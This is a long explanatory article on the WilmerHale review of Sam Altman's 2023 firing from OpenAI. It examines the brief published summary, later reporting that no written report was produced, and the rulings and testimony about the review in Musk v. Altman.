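# OpenAI's Unpublished WilmerHale Review of Sam Altman's Firing

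## The firing, the review and the summary OpenAI published

On 17 November 2023 the board of directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the company agreed to take him back, and the agreement included an independent investigation into what had happened. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation between December 2023 and March 2024. OpenAI closed the review on 8 March 2024 by publishing a summary of the findings a little over 400 words long. OpenAI has not published a report, and according to reporting in 2026, WilmerHale never wrote one.

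### The firing and the deal that reversed it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. The board was small and its independent directors held no equity, yet it could dismiss the head of a fast-growing business without asking investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the firing a minute before the public did, according to Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024).

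OpenAI (2023) announced that day that, after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which got in the way of its work. The announcement gave no other reason and no example. The directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also removed Altman's ally Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit as president. In later documents, OpenAI calls the board of that day "the prior Board".

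After the firing, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to quit. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal in principle. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) sets out the terms. Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Metz's *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (2023) reported that the return became official on 29 November.

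On 20 November, a day before the deal, Emmett Shear, whom the prior Board had just made interim chief executive, posted a plan for his first 30 days. Shear (2023) promised to hire an independent investigator to look into the whole process and "generate a full report", a pledge that The Hill also reported. Shear was out of the job within days, but an inquiry remained part of the deal because the outgoing directors insisted on it. According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, Altman's side had first wanted every director to resign, and the investigation was one of the few things the board got in return for the directors' departures. A person familiar with the matter, cited in The Day's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members*, expected it to cover all aspects of recent events, including Altman's own role. A source in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) said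 the directors had gradually lost trust in Altman and pointed to no serious wrongdoing.

It was unclear from the start whether anyone outside OpenAI would see the results, and Platformer warned in late November that nothing guaranteed it. In messages to staff that OpenAI posted when Altman returned, Altman mentioned "an independent review of recent events" and Taylor mentioned a board committee to oversee it. Neither repeated Shear's promise of a full report.

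### The committee, the lawyers and legal privilege

The committee, which OpenAI later called the Special Committee, consisted of Taylor and Summers. On 8 December 2023, Taylor announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale, whose lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin would lead the review. D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, did not sit on the committee. Taylor and Summers had played no part in the firing, but they owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and they later recommended that the Board endorse the decision to bring him back.

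Hiring lawyers to investigate, rather than consultants or academics, can bring an investigation under two protections in American law. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of legal proceedings. The privilege belongs to the client, so OpenAI can give it up but WilmerHale can't. It doesn't cover the underlying facts, which others can still establish by another route. Work-product protection shields material that lawyers prepare in anticipation of litigation, such as interview notes. A client can lose, or "waive", either protection, for example by disclosing the protected material to outsiders, so a company that publishes part of what its lawyers told it may put some of the rest at risk.

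### What the summary contains

The review took thirteen weeks. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced its completion, along with several new directors, and put the summary at the bottom of the same page. The summary is 412 words long, excluding its heading. The first 120 words describe how the Special Committee hired WilmerHale and how the firm conducted the review. Another 29 describe in general terms the issues it evaluated, and the last 70 give the committee's response. The remaining 193 words, in seven sentences, describe what WilmerHale found, but nobody has presented them as the firm's own wording. The committee released the text, which refers to WilmerHale in the third person throughout and isn't signed by the firm.

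WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and evaluated "various corporate actions". The interviewees included members of the prior Board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and "other pertinent witnesses". The committee added that it had given the firm the resources and authority it needed, and that current and former directors and many employees had cooperated. This is evidence of effort, but weaker evidence of quality, which depends on whose documents the lawyers had and how freely people talked to them. One interviewee told the Washington Post that WilmerHale offered no way to share information confidentially, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

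The committee wrote that WilmerHale "briefed" it several times on the progress and conclusions of the review. The word could describe either a purely oral briefing or one accompanied by a long document.

### Reading the findings

The main finding, which appears twice in slightly different words, is that a breakdown in trust between the prior Board and Altman led to the events of 17 November. The summary doesn't explain what caused the breakdown, as Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* on the day it was published. One person may have lied, the others may have misjudged him, or trust may have worn away through many small things that no one would call a lie. The public explanation had barely changed after thirteen weeks of investigation. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) quotes an internal memo, leaked the day after the firing, that had already blamed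 a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board and ruled out "malfeasance".

The sentence in the summary that comes closest to addressing the charge against Altman concerns the prior Board's announcement, which alleged that he had not been candid. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The finding is that the directors acted on the reason they gave and were not using it to cover some other motive. Nowhere in the 412-word summary does the committee report a finding on whether the allegation was true.

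WilmerHale's finding that the prior Board's announcement accurately described its decision and reasons is also a little hard to reconcile with another finding. The announcement said Altman's departure followed a deliberative review, but WilmerHale found that the directors acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no advance notice, and neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman answer their concerns. The two findings are consistent on a strict reading, because the first does not mention the announcement's account of the process. It therefore does not establish that the whole announcement was accurate. WilmerHale also found that the prior Board expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. The published summary does not describe those challenges either.

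People have probably relied most on the finding about safety. According to the summary, the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or from concerns about the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. This finding about motive leaves open whether directors had safety concerns that they did not act on, and whether any such concerns, theirs or the staff's, had merit. Axios reported in November 2023 that the directors saw safe development as their main job and felt unable to do it if they could not trust what Altman told them. The finding would be true of a director who reasoned that way, because the director would have had no complaint about any product, but safety would still be why the lost trust mattered. The list of excluded concerns does cover statements to investors, and the Washington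 Post reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into whether the company had misled investors at the time. But the list leaves out what Altman told his own board, which was the subject of the original accusation.

The last of the seven sentences contains two findings, that the prior Board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman" and that "his conduct did not mandate removal". Together they mean that the board was allowed to fire Altman but not required to. The findings are consistent, since directors may be free either to dismiss or to keep a manager who has lost their confidence. Some readers took them for a split verdict. Gerut wrote that the company had absolved the board for firing Altman while finding that it should not have done so, but the sentence does not include a finding that the board should have kept him.

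The meaning of the six-word clause about removal depends on the standard the lawyers applied, which the committee did not state. They might have used the law, the nonprofit's bylaws, a company policy or their own sense of good governance. Few rules require a board to remove a chief executive, so conduct can be bad without requiring removal. The phrase "found no wrongdoing" in Semafor's *Sam Altman reinstated to OpenAI board* (2024) therefore overstates the result, because the summary contains no such finding. The clause about removal is its only assessment of Altman's conduct. The other findings concern the prior Board's motives, expectations, procedure and powers, or its relationship with Altman.

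After reviewing the findings, the Special Committee recommended that the full Board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire Altman and Brockman, and it expressed "full confidence" in both. The Board then did the same. These decisions carry some weight as evidence, because the committee's members, Taylor and Summers, had heard far more than the public has and would have found it awkward to express full confidence after a really damning account. But the summary does not attribute that confidence to WilmerHale, or record that the firm recommended keeping Altman. Before the new directors joined, the full Board apparently consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the committee held two of the three votes on the body it was advising. Taylor called the conclusion unanimous, which would mean that D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, now backed him.

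The summary gives readers little with which to check any of this. WilmerHale evaluated "management and governance issues" that had reached the prior Board, plus others it came across itself, but the summary identifies none of them. Readers therefore cannot tell which allegations the firm examined, what evidence it had on each, or which it thought well founded. The summary names no witnesses and gives no exact number of interviews. It does not explicitly state that the lawyers interviewed Altman, though as an executive and a former director he belongs to two of the groups it lists. In a joint statement that Axios quoted, Toner and McCauley recalled telling the investigators that "deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable", but the summary does not reveal how WilmerHale assessed that view.

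### What Taylor told reporters

Taylor and Altman held a conference call with journalists on the day of publication, and some of what Taylor told them is not in the written summary. He described a breakdown in trust "between the prior board, and Sam and Greg", as quoted most fully in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). The written findings mention only Altman in that connection. Taylor also said the review had concluded "that the board acted in good faith". The summary does not explicitly include this finding, which favours the directors who fired Altman because it concerns the honesty of their purpose and not just whether they had the discretion to act.

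Accounts of the call differ on safety. In OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), a digest of another outlet's story, Taylor kept to the written summary, saying that the prior Board's concerns were not about safety, finances or statements to customers and that it was "simply a breakdown in trust". In the Washington Post's paraphrase, which thezvi reproduces, Taylor explained that the review had found no evidence of financial or safety wrongdoing at the company. That is a much bigger claim, because it would mean that the lawyers had looked for such wrongdoing and found none, whereas the summary reports only what motivated the directors. The Post did not quote Taylor directly on this point, so he may have gone beyond the summary or the newspaper may have compressed what he said. The written summary is safer to rely on.

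Altman, who was sitting next to Taylor, told the reporters he was "pleased this whole thing is over". He complained of leaks by people with an agenda and apologized for a dispute with a former director that he could have handled "with more grace and care". He also thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for a thorough investigation.

OpenAI announced changes to its governance the same day. The Board adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and set up additional board committees, including one for mission and strategy. Altman rejoined the Board, and three new directors joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery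 company Instacart. OpenAI did not link these reforms to the review's findings in its announcement, so the new hotline, for example, does not show that the lawyers found employees afraid to speak up. A board recovering from a public crisis might well have adopted the same measures without any investigation. When Axios asked about the review, OpenAI confirmed that it would reveal nothing beyond the blog post.

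## Whether a written report exists, according to reporters and insiders

Two years after OpenAI declined to reveal anything beyond its blog post, two reporters wrote that WilmerHale had never produced a longer document. Until then, it was natural to suppose that OpenAI was withholding one. The reporters are probably right, but their sources' allegations about how OpenAI set up the review are harder to check.

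### How the public account changed

A month after Shear promised a full report, it was no longer clear that there would be one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023), published twelve days after Taylor named the firm, called it a key question whether WilmerHale would produce a written report. Taylor's spokeswoman had nothing to share about the investigation, and WilmerHale declined to comment. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told the outlet that publicizing the findings of an internal investigation is generally not in a company's interest. A company that takes this view might well choose not to have a written report, since one could leak.

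Shortly before the announcement, it was still unclear whether OpenAI would publish a full report or a synopsis. GZERO Media's *OpenAI's Altman incident under investigation* reported only that WilmerHale would soon "present its findings" to the board, which a firm can do through a written report, slides or a conversation.

When the summary came out on 8 March 2024, some journalists wrote as though there were a report behind it. Law360's *OpenAI Details WilmerHale Report As Altman Rejoins Board* uses the word in its headline, although its opening sentence mentions only an investigation. Gerut described the text OpenAI had posted as both a summary of WilmerHale's findings and "the published review". This is weak evidence that a longer document existed, because OpenAI had written only that WilmerHale "briefed" the Special Committee, and people use "report" loosely for whatever an investigator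 tells a client. Still, the assumption was reasonable, since a summary normally condenses something longer.

The account changed on 6 April 2026, when The New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that WilmerHale had produced no written report and had given its findings in oral briefings. Tech Brew repeated this the same day, writing that the independent investigation "didn't end up producing a written report".

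Some writers still used the older wording. In *OpenAI #16*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the New Yorker article at length and complains that the investigation "failed to even release a report", which implies that one existed. In a passage he quotes, Farrow and Marantz themselves wrote of questions about "the integrity of the report". Given what they had found, they presumably meant the review or its conclusions.

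### What "unpublished report" can mean

If WilmerHale did write a report and OpenAI has it, the company could publish it at any time, at the risk of waiving legal privilege. A director who joined later could ask to read it. If it became public, anyone could compare it with the summary's seven sentences of findings and see what the committee had left out.

If Farrow and Marantz are right, OpenAI has no report to release. The findings survive in the memories of the people who gave and heard the briefings, and in any notes they took at the time. People who call on OpenAI to publish the report would then be asking for somebody to write one, more than two years after the event. The writer would have to rely on old notes and would know about everything that had happened since, including the lawsuits, so the result would be a poor guide to what Taylor and Summers heard in early 2024. The published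 summary would also be more important than it seems, because it might be the fullest finished account of the findings.

Other written records may exist even if there is no report. Lawyers who interview dozens of people nearly always keep notes, and they often brief a client from slides or an outline. The committee may also have kept minutes. Farrow and Marantz's claim is compatible with all of this, and the safest reading of it is that WilmerHale never wrote a formal account of its evidence and conclusions. It could therefore be true both that there is no report and that OpenAI is withholding WilmerHale's written work.

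### Who heard the findings

Taylor and Summers certainly heard the oral briefings, since WilmerHale briefed their committee. Accounts conflict on whether the directors who arrived later did. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed all the board members who joined in the aftermath of his reinstatement had received the briefings. In the passage that thezvi quotes, a person whom the reporters described as having direct knowledge of the situation replied, "That's an absolute, outright lie."

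If even one director was not briefed, Altman's statement was false, though not necessarily a lie. He spoke of what he believed, and the subject of an inquiry should not be arranging its briefings. But he has sat on the board with these directors since March 2024 and could have asked them. The anonymous source is hard to assess, because "direct knowledge of the situation" might describe a director who was never briefed, a lawyer who knows who attended, or someone who heard about it from either.

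The dispute matters more if there is no written report, because a director who missed the briefings would then have to rely on what Taylor, Summers or the lawyers choose to pass on. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo joined the board on the day the review closed, and part of their job is to supervise the chief executive. A written report would have let them read the evidence for themselves.

Some board members also told the reporters that continuing questions about the review could create what one called "a need for another investigation". It is unclear from the quoted passage whether they were current or former directors. If they were current directors, the board is less settled on the matter than its 2024 statement of full confidence suggested. Many current and former employees told the reporters they were shocked by how little OpenAI had disclosed. Their reaction is good evidence that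 staff had expected more disclosure, but few employees would have known what WilmerHale delivered.

### Allegations about how OpenAI set up the review

Nobody disputes that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Zvi Mowshowitz, a longstanding critic of Altman, goes much further in his retelling of the New Yorker article. He writes that Altman got the two men to abandon the promised investigation of his earlier conduct, and that they then confined the review to narrow claims of possible criminality and looked for a way to "acquit" him. Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake". His paraphrase is hostile and may be blunter than anything the sources told the reporters. It also leaves out that the outgoing directors, who had just fired Altman, accepted Taylor and Summers as part of the same deal.

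The allegation about scope is the most serious one because the prior Board's case was cumulative. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said the reporters had looked for a single decisive act behind the firing but found an accumulation of smaller episodes. Sutskever had assembled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material for his fellow directors, and one of his memos opens with a list of what he considered Altman's consistent patterns, the first of which is "Lying". The article's examples include offering the same job to two people and misrepresenting safety requirements. Farrow and Marantz acknowledged that a reader might dismiss any one of these alone.

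If WilmerHale took such episodes one at a time and asked only whether each broke the law, it could have cleared Altman of every one without considering the prior Board's question, which was whether the directors could rely on what he told them. Its finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" might then mean little more than that the firm found no crime. The summary describes a broader assignment, but it doesn't show whether the lawyers had Sutskever's memos, which he had sent as disappearing messages.

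A narrow scope could also have an innocent explanation. De Bretteville told Bloomberg Law that companies generally design these investigations to find compliance failures and to head off complaints that the board did nothing. A committee that ordered a standard investigation would have got an inquiry into violations without anyone conspiring to protect Altman. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said in the same article that the inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" for restoring the confidence of investors and employees. Neither man claimed inside knowledge, and both spoke more than two months before the review ended, so their remarks show only that outside lawyers could foresee this criticism.

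WilmerHale had conflicting incentives. OpenAI was the client, and the firm depends on large companies hiring it for such work. But its reputation had just suffered from a congressional hearing for which it had prepared the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, and an obvious whitewash would have damaged it further. One of the two lead lawyers, Sahni, had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become the firm's managing partner.

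Less information is available about the interviews. Taylor and Summers later wrote that Toner and McCauley had provided ample input and that the committee had considered it carefully. One interviewee complained to the Washington Post about the lack of a confidential channel. This is partly ordinary practice, because lawyers who investigate for a company usually warn employees that they represent the company and that it will decide what happens to anything employees tell them. But Altman was already back as chief executive when the interviews began, so an employee who reported something damaging would have been giving it to a company he ran. A confidential channel might have brought in evidence that the lawyers never heard.

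Lawyers involved in the review have defended it as independent, careful and comprehensive. They know far more about the work than their critics do, but they are judging their own performance, and outsiders can't check these claims without seeing the record. One of OpenAI's new directors saw no need for a formal written report, which would be a strange position to take if the company had one.

### How much weight the reporting can bear

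Farrow and Marantz spent more than a year on the article and spoke to over a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself many times. The number of sources is weak evidence here, because the article covers his whole career and only a small group can know at first hand whether WilmerHale wrote a report: the two committee members, the lawyers, and perhaps a few other directors and OpenAI's in-house counsel. The article's best-known documents are evidence about Altman's conduct, but they predate the review and so can't show what the lawyers wrote in 2024. Sutskever compiled his memos before the firing, and the more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, date from his time at OpenAI, which he left in 2020.

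The later coverage doesn't independently confirm the New Yorker article either, because Tech Brew, thezvi and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) all drew on it.

Many people in this story have reasons to want Altman to look bad. Sutskever and Amodei later founded competing companies, and Elon Musk is suing OpenAI. Farrow told WNYC Studios that rivals had pressed him with damaging claims about Altman's private life, in some cases through intermediaries whom Musk was paying. The reporters spent months investigating those claims, found no evidence for them, and published that result. The rivals' efforts are a reason to be wary of anonymous sources on OpenAI, but the reporters' rejection of a sensational story is a reason to trust these two somewhat more. Condé Nast, which owns their magazine, has a commercial agreement with OpenAI,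 which if anything would favour gentler coverage.

Readers have disagreed about the article's reliability, though none of the objections described here concerns WilmerHale. In *Questions raised about OpenAI leader's trustworthiness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter cited Farrow's record, including his reporting on Harvey Weinstein, and thought the work was good. Another commenter, who had seen journalists misdescribe events the commenter knew about personally, thought the article might exaggerate. The investor Paul Graham has publicly disputed the article's account of how Altman left Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Graham co-founded, but thezvi concluded that Graham had misdescribed what the reporters wrote.

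The best support for the claim that there was no written report comes from people who had no wish to embarrass OpenAI. Altman's answer about the later directors, as quoted, was about who had attended the briefings, and he assumed that the briefings were oral. The new director defended the lack of a formal report. OpenAI's 2024 text mentions briefings but no document. The company could also easily refute the claim by stating that a report exists, without revealing its contents.

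The allegations about scope and independence have no comparable support from the other side. They depend on what Taylor and Summers asked WilmerHale to do, which the two men and the firm's lawyers would know. A law firm and its client normally set out the task in an engagement letter, which would show whether the committee limited the review to possible crimes.

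## What the court records in Musk v. Altman show

Documents like an engagement letter rarely become public without a court order. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing, and most of the people involved testified under oath. The case produced a good deal of evidence about Altman and the prior Board, but very little about WilmerHale's work.

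Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its nonprofit purpose to enrich themselves. Altman's firing mattered to the case partly because, as Fortune (2025) reported, it led investors to insist that the nonprofit's board never again put their money at risk. It also mattered because Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and needed jurors to distrust him.

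### The documents about the firing

In July 2025 Thomas Hixson, the magistrate judge who handled disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing. Hixson agreed that they were relevant to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims, according to *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman. MLex's summary of the order, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025), does not mention WilmerHale. Documents about the firing could include documents about the review, but such an order doesn't normally override attorney-client privilege. OpenAI could have produced board emails from November 2023 and still withheld what the lawyers told the Special Committee.

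Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce a second memo he had written, which criticized Brockman and which his lawyers had not given to Musk's side. In October 2025 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld that order and noted that the board had reviewed the memo before it fired Altman, as MLex (2025) reported.

Sutskever also answered questions about the review in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which a user posted on the forum LessWrong, he confirmed that the law firm had interviewed him but could not remember its name. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and he said no. When she asked about the integrity of the investigation, he replied that he had been "too removed from those procedures" and agreed that he could not judge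 it either way.

This is weak support for the review. Sutskever had no complaint about the two committee members, but he knew little about what they did. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and he still held a stake in the company. WilmerHale did interview Sutskever, who had compiled the case against Altman, and this is more useful to know because the published summary names no witnesses. It is unclear from the excerpts whether the lawyers had his 52-page memo.

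### Musk's attempt to keep the review from the jury

Eddy's questions suggested that OpenAI hoped to present the review at trial as an independent check. On 24 February 2026, Musk's lawyers tried to prevent this by filing a motion in limine, a pretrial request that the judge keep certain evidence from the jury. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relayed a Reuters story, they expected OpenAI to give jurors a one-sided summary of WilmerHale's conclusions while limiting how far Musk's side could examine the scope and independence of the work. They argued that jurors might then rely on the reputation of a prominent firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

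Musk had an interest in excluding a review that ended with the Special Committee expressing full confidence in Altman, but the complaint has merit regardless of who makes it. If a director testifies that independent lawyers looked into the firing and found nothing that required Altman's removal, the other side will want to know what the lawyers were looking for, what they read and what they left out. If those answers are privileged, the jury hears the lawyers' conclusion without the answers that might undermine it.

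PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI "has not made the report public". This was about six weeks before The New Yorker reported that there was no written report, so the wording probably reflects most people's assumption at the time that one existed.

### What Gonzalez Rogers decided

Gonzalez Rogers granted the motion in part in *Pretrial Order No. 2*, issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 25 March 2026. She allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but OpenAI's witnesses could not tell jurors that the company had relied on an independent investigation by a well-known firm. She wrote that it is neither surprising nor controversial for an organization to rely on its lawyers' advice, so generic testimony to that effect was harmless. But OpenAI could not strengthen its position by describing the scope or nature of the investigation.

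She reasoned that this "would require a mini-trial on the investigation itself". If OpenAI had told jurors that the review was independent, Musk would have been entitled to dispute it. His lawyers could have asked how Taylor and Summers came to be on the committee, what they told WilmerHale to examine and whether witnesses could speak freely. OpenAI would have responded with its own evidence or claimed privilege. Jurors would have spent days on the quality of a 2024 inquiry when their task was to decide whether OpenAI's founders had wronged Musk.

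Gonzalez Rogers set a similar limit when OpenAI wanted to tell the jury that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its restructuring. Witnesses could mention the negotiations but not the outcome, partly because nobody from either office would be there to face cross-examination. She called that dispute a "mini-trial" too, along with two others unrelated to the firing. Her WilmerHale ruling was therefore meant to keep the trial fair and manageable, and was not a criticism of the firm.

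The judge also saw no basis to admit the five exhibits attached to the motion: resolutions to be adopted, the press release recounting the results, two sets of emails about media coverage, and a social media post by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the firing. None is a report by WilmerHale, which is consistent with later reporting that the firm never wrote one. This does not prove that no report exists, because OpenAI could have withheld one as privileged.

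Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether the investigation was thorough or independent, or whether a written report exists. She also did not decide whether OpenAI had waived privilege by publishing its summary. She resolved the motion without addressing Musk's complaint about what she paraphrased as "selective privilege disclosures", a phrase that suggests OpenAI had revealed some material about the review and withheld the rest. *Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) described the investigation as excluded, which is nearly right, although jurors could still learn that OpenAI had talked to lawyers.

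Because of the ruling, the trial revealed little about the oral briefings. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* listed Taylor, one of the two people known to have heard them, among the witnesses. But OpenAI could not use him to describe the investigation, and Musk had asked the judge to exclude the subject.

The review came up on 6 May in the testimony of Shivon Zilis, one of Musk's witnesses, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 and had left before the firing. She said the aftermath had worried her. Her main concern was that the firm OpenAI hired to investigate had not, in her view, shared what really happened with the public. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported the remark from the courtroom. Zilis has four children with Musk, and the judge had ruled that the relationship was highly relevant to her credibility.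 She also seems to have had no inside knowledge of the firing, because she texted Altman at the time that she had no idea what was going on. Her complaint is better directed at OpenAI, because publication was not WilmerHale's decision.

### What witnesses said about Altman's candour

The ruling allowed witnesses to testify about the firing itself. Their testimony helps answer two questions that the published summary left open: what destroyed the prior Board's trust in Altman, and whether he had misled people.

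In a video deposition that jurors watched in early May, Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing (quoted in Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said the directors had acted on a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Her account agrees with the prior Board's announcement on the day of the firing, and so with WilmerHale's finding that the announcement accurately described the Board's reasons.

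She gave at least one concrete example. She learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and she told the court she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Zilis, who was still a director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. "Not consistently candid" could describe failing to tell directors about a product, though that is not the same as lying to them. The two women agree that the board was not told, and OpenAI could easily have contradicted them if it had been.

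Murati's evidence is probably more valuable because she worked directly with Altman and had supported his return. She testified, also by video, that he undermined her, set executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear, and that problems continued after his reinstatement. According to a summary in Particle News' *OpenAI Trial*, she also said under oath that he had once falsely claimed lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board.

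The same episode appears in Sutskever's memo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the model, but the memo does not independently confirm Murati's testimony. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had heard the story from Murati and believed her. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo also came from Murati.

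If Murati's account is right, the episode makes the summary's finding on safety less reassuring. A false statement about whether a model needs a safety review is a failure both of candour and of the process OpenAI was supposed to use to catch dangerous models.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, described his version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. His answer is somewhat relevant to WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", because it suggests a standard for judging that conduct, which the published summary lacks. It does not contradict the finding, because Schizer was assuming that Molo could prove the facts, and a board can refuse to accept conduct without dismissing the person responsible.

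Sutskever confirmed in testimony on 11 May that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put the current value of his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, which gave him a strong reason not to damage the company, but he also runs a competitor. Two former directors and a former safety worker were witnesses on 7 May, and one of them described "a toxic culture of lying", according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims*.

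On 12 May, Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This general denial is hard to weigh against particular allegations. But several of his accusers were describing the same events to one another in 2023, so their agreement under oath is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

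### What witnesses said about the prior Board

The testimony gives firmer support to the findings that criticized the directors. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted on a shortened timeline and without a full inquiry. Sutskever, who voted for the firing, said in his deposition that "the process was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had suggested in his memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. He said he had learned how much first-hand knowledge matters, and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Neither was defending Altman's honesty, so they had no obvious reason to invent faults in the case against him.

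Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, so the haste was not simply carelessness. He withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he knew of them. This at least explains why Altman had no chance to respond, which WilmerHale's published findings do not.

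According to Sutskever, the directors were also unprepared for what followed. Over the weekend after the firing, they held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea, and it soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. The call suggests that the board had no plan for the days after the firing, which fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company.

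### The verdict

Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying during the trial that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. That conclusion did not require jurors to decide whether Altman had misled his directors or to assess WilmerHale's findings.

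A verdict on the merits might not have settled these questions either. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told The American Lawyer (2026) that the core allegation was that Altman and Brockman made false promises to Musk in 2017 and 2018 about OpenAI's future structure. The jury could have decided whether to believe Musk about those promises without reaching any view on what Altman told his board in 2023.

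## The arguments for and against publishing the findings

The trial ended without revealing what WilmerHale told the Special Committee. Critics want OpenAI to release more than the published summary, while Taylor and Summers have defended the review without publicly explaining why the company released so little. Apart from the two lawyers in Bloomberg Law's article, hardly any lawyers or governance scholars have commented on the review under their own names, so the legal case for confidentiality has to rest mostly on general law and what other organizations have done.

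### Conclusions without evidence

Reporters immediately complained that they had nothing to check. Heath, in *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing*, called the summary "frustratingly light on details" and noted that its language was as vague as the prior Board's. Before the committee hired a firm, Platformer had already seen a case for publishing at least part of the results. The complaint holds even if the findings are right, because readers can't judge the conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" without knowing what the conduct was.

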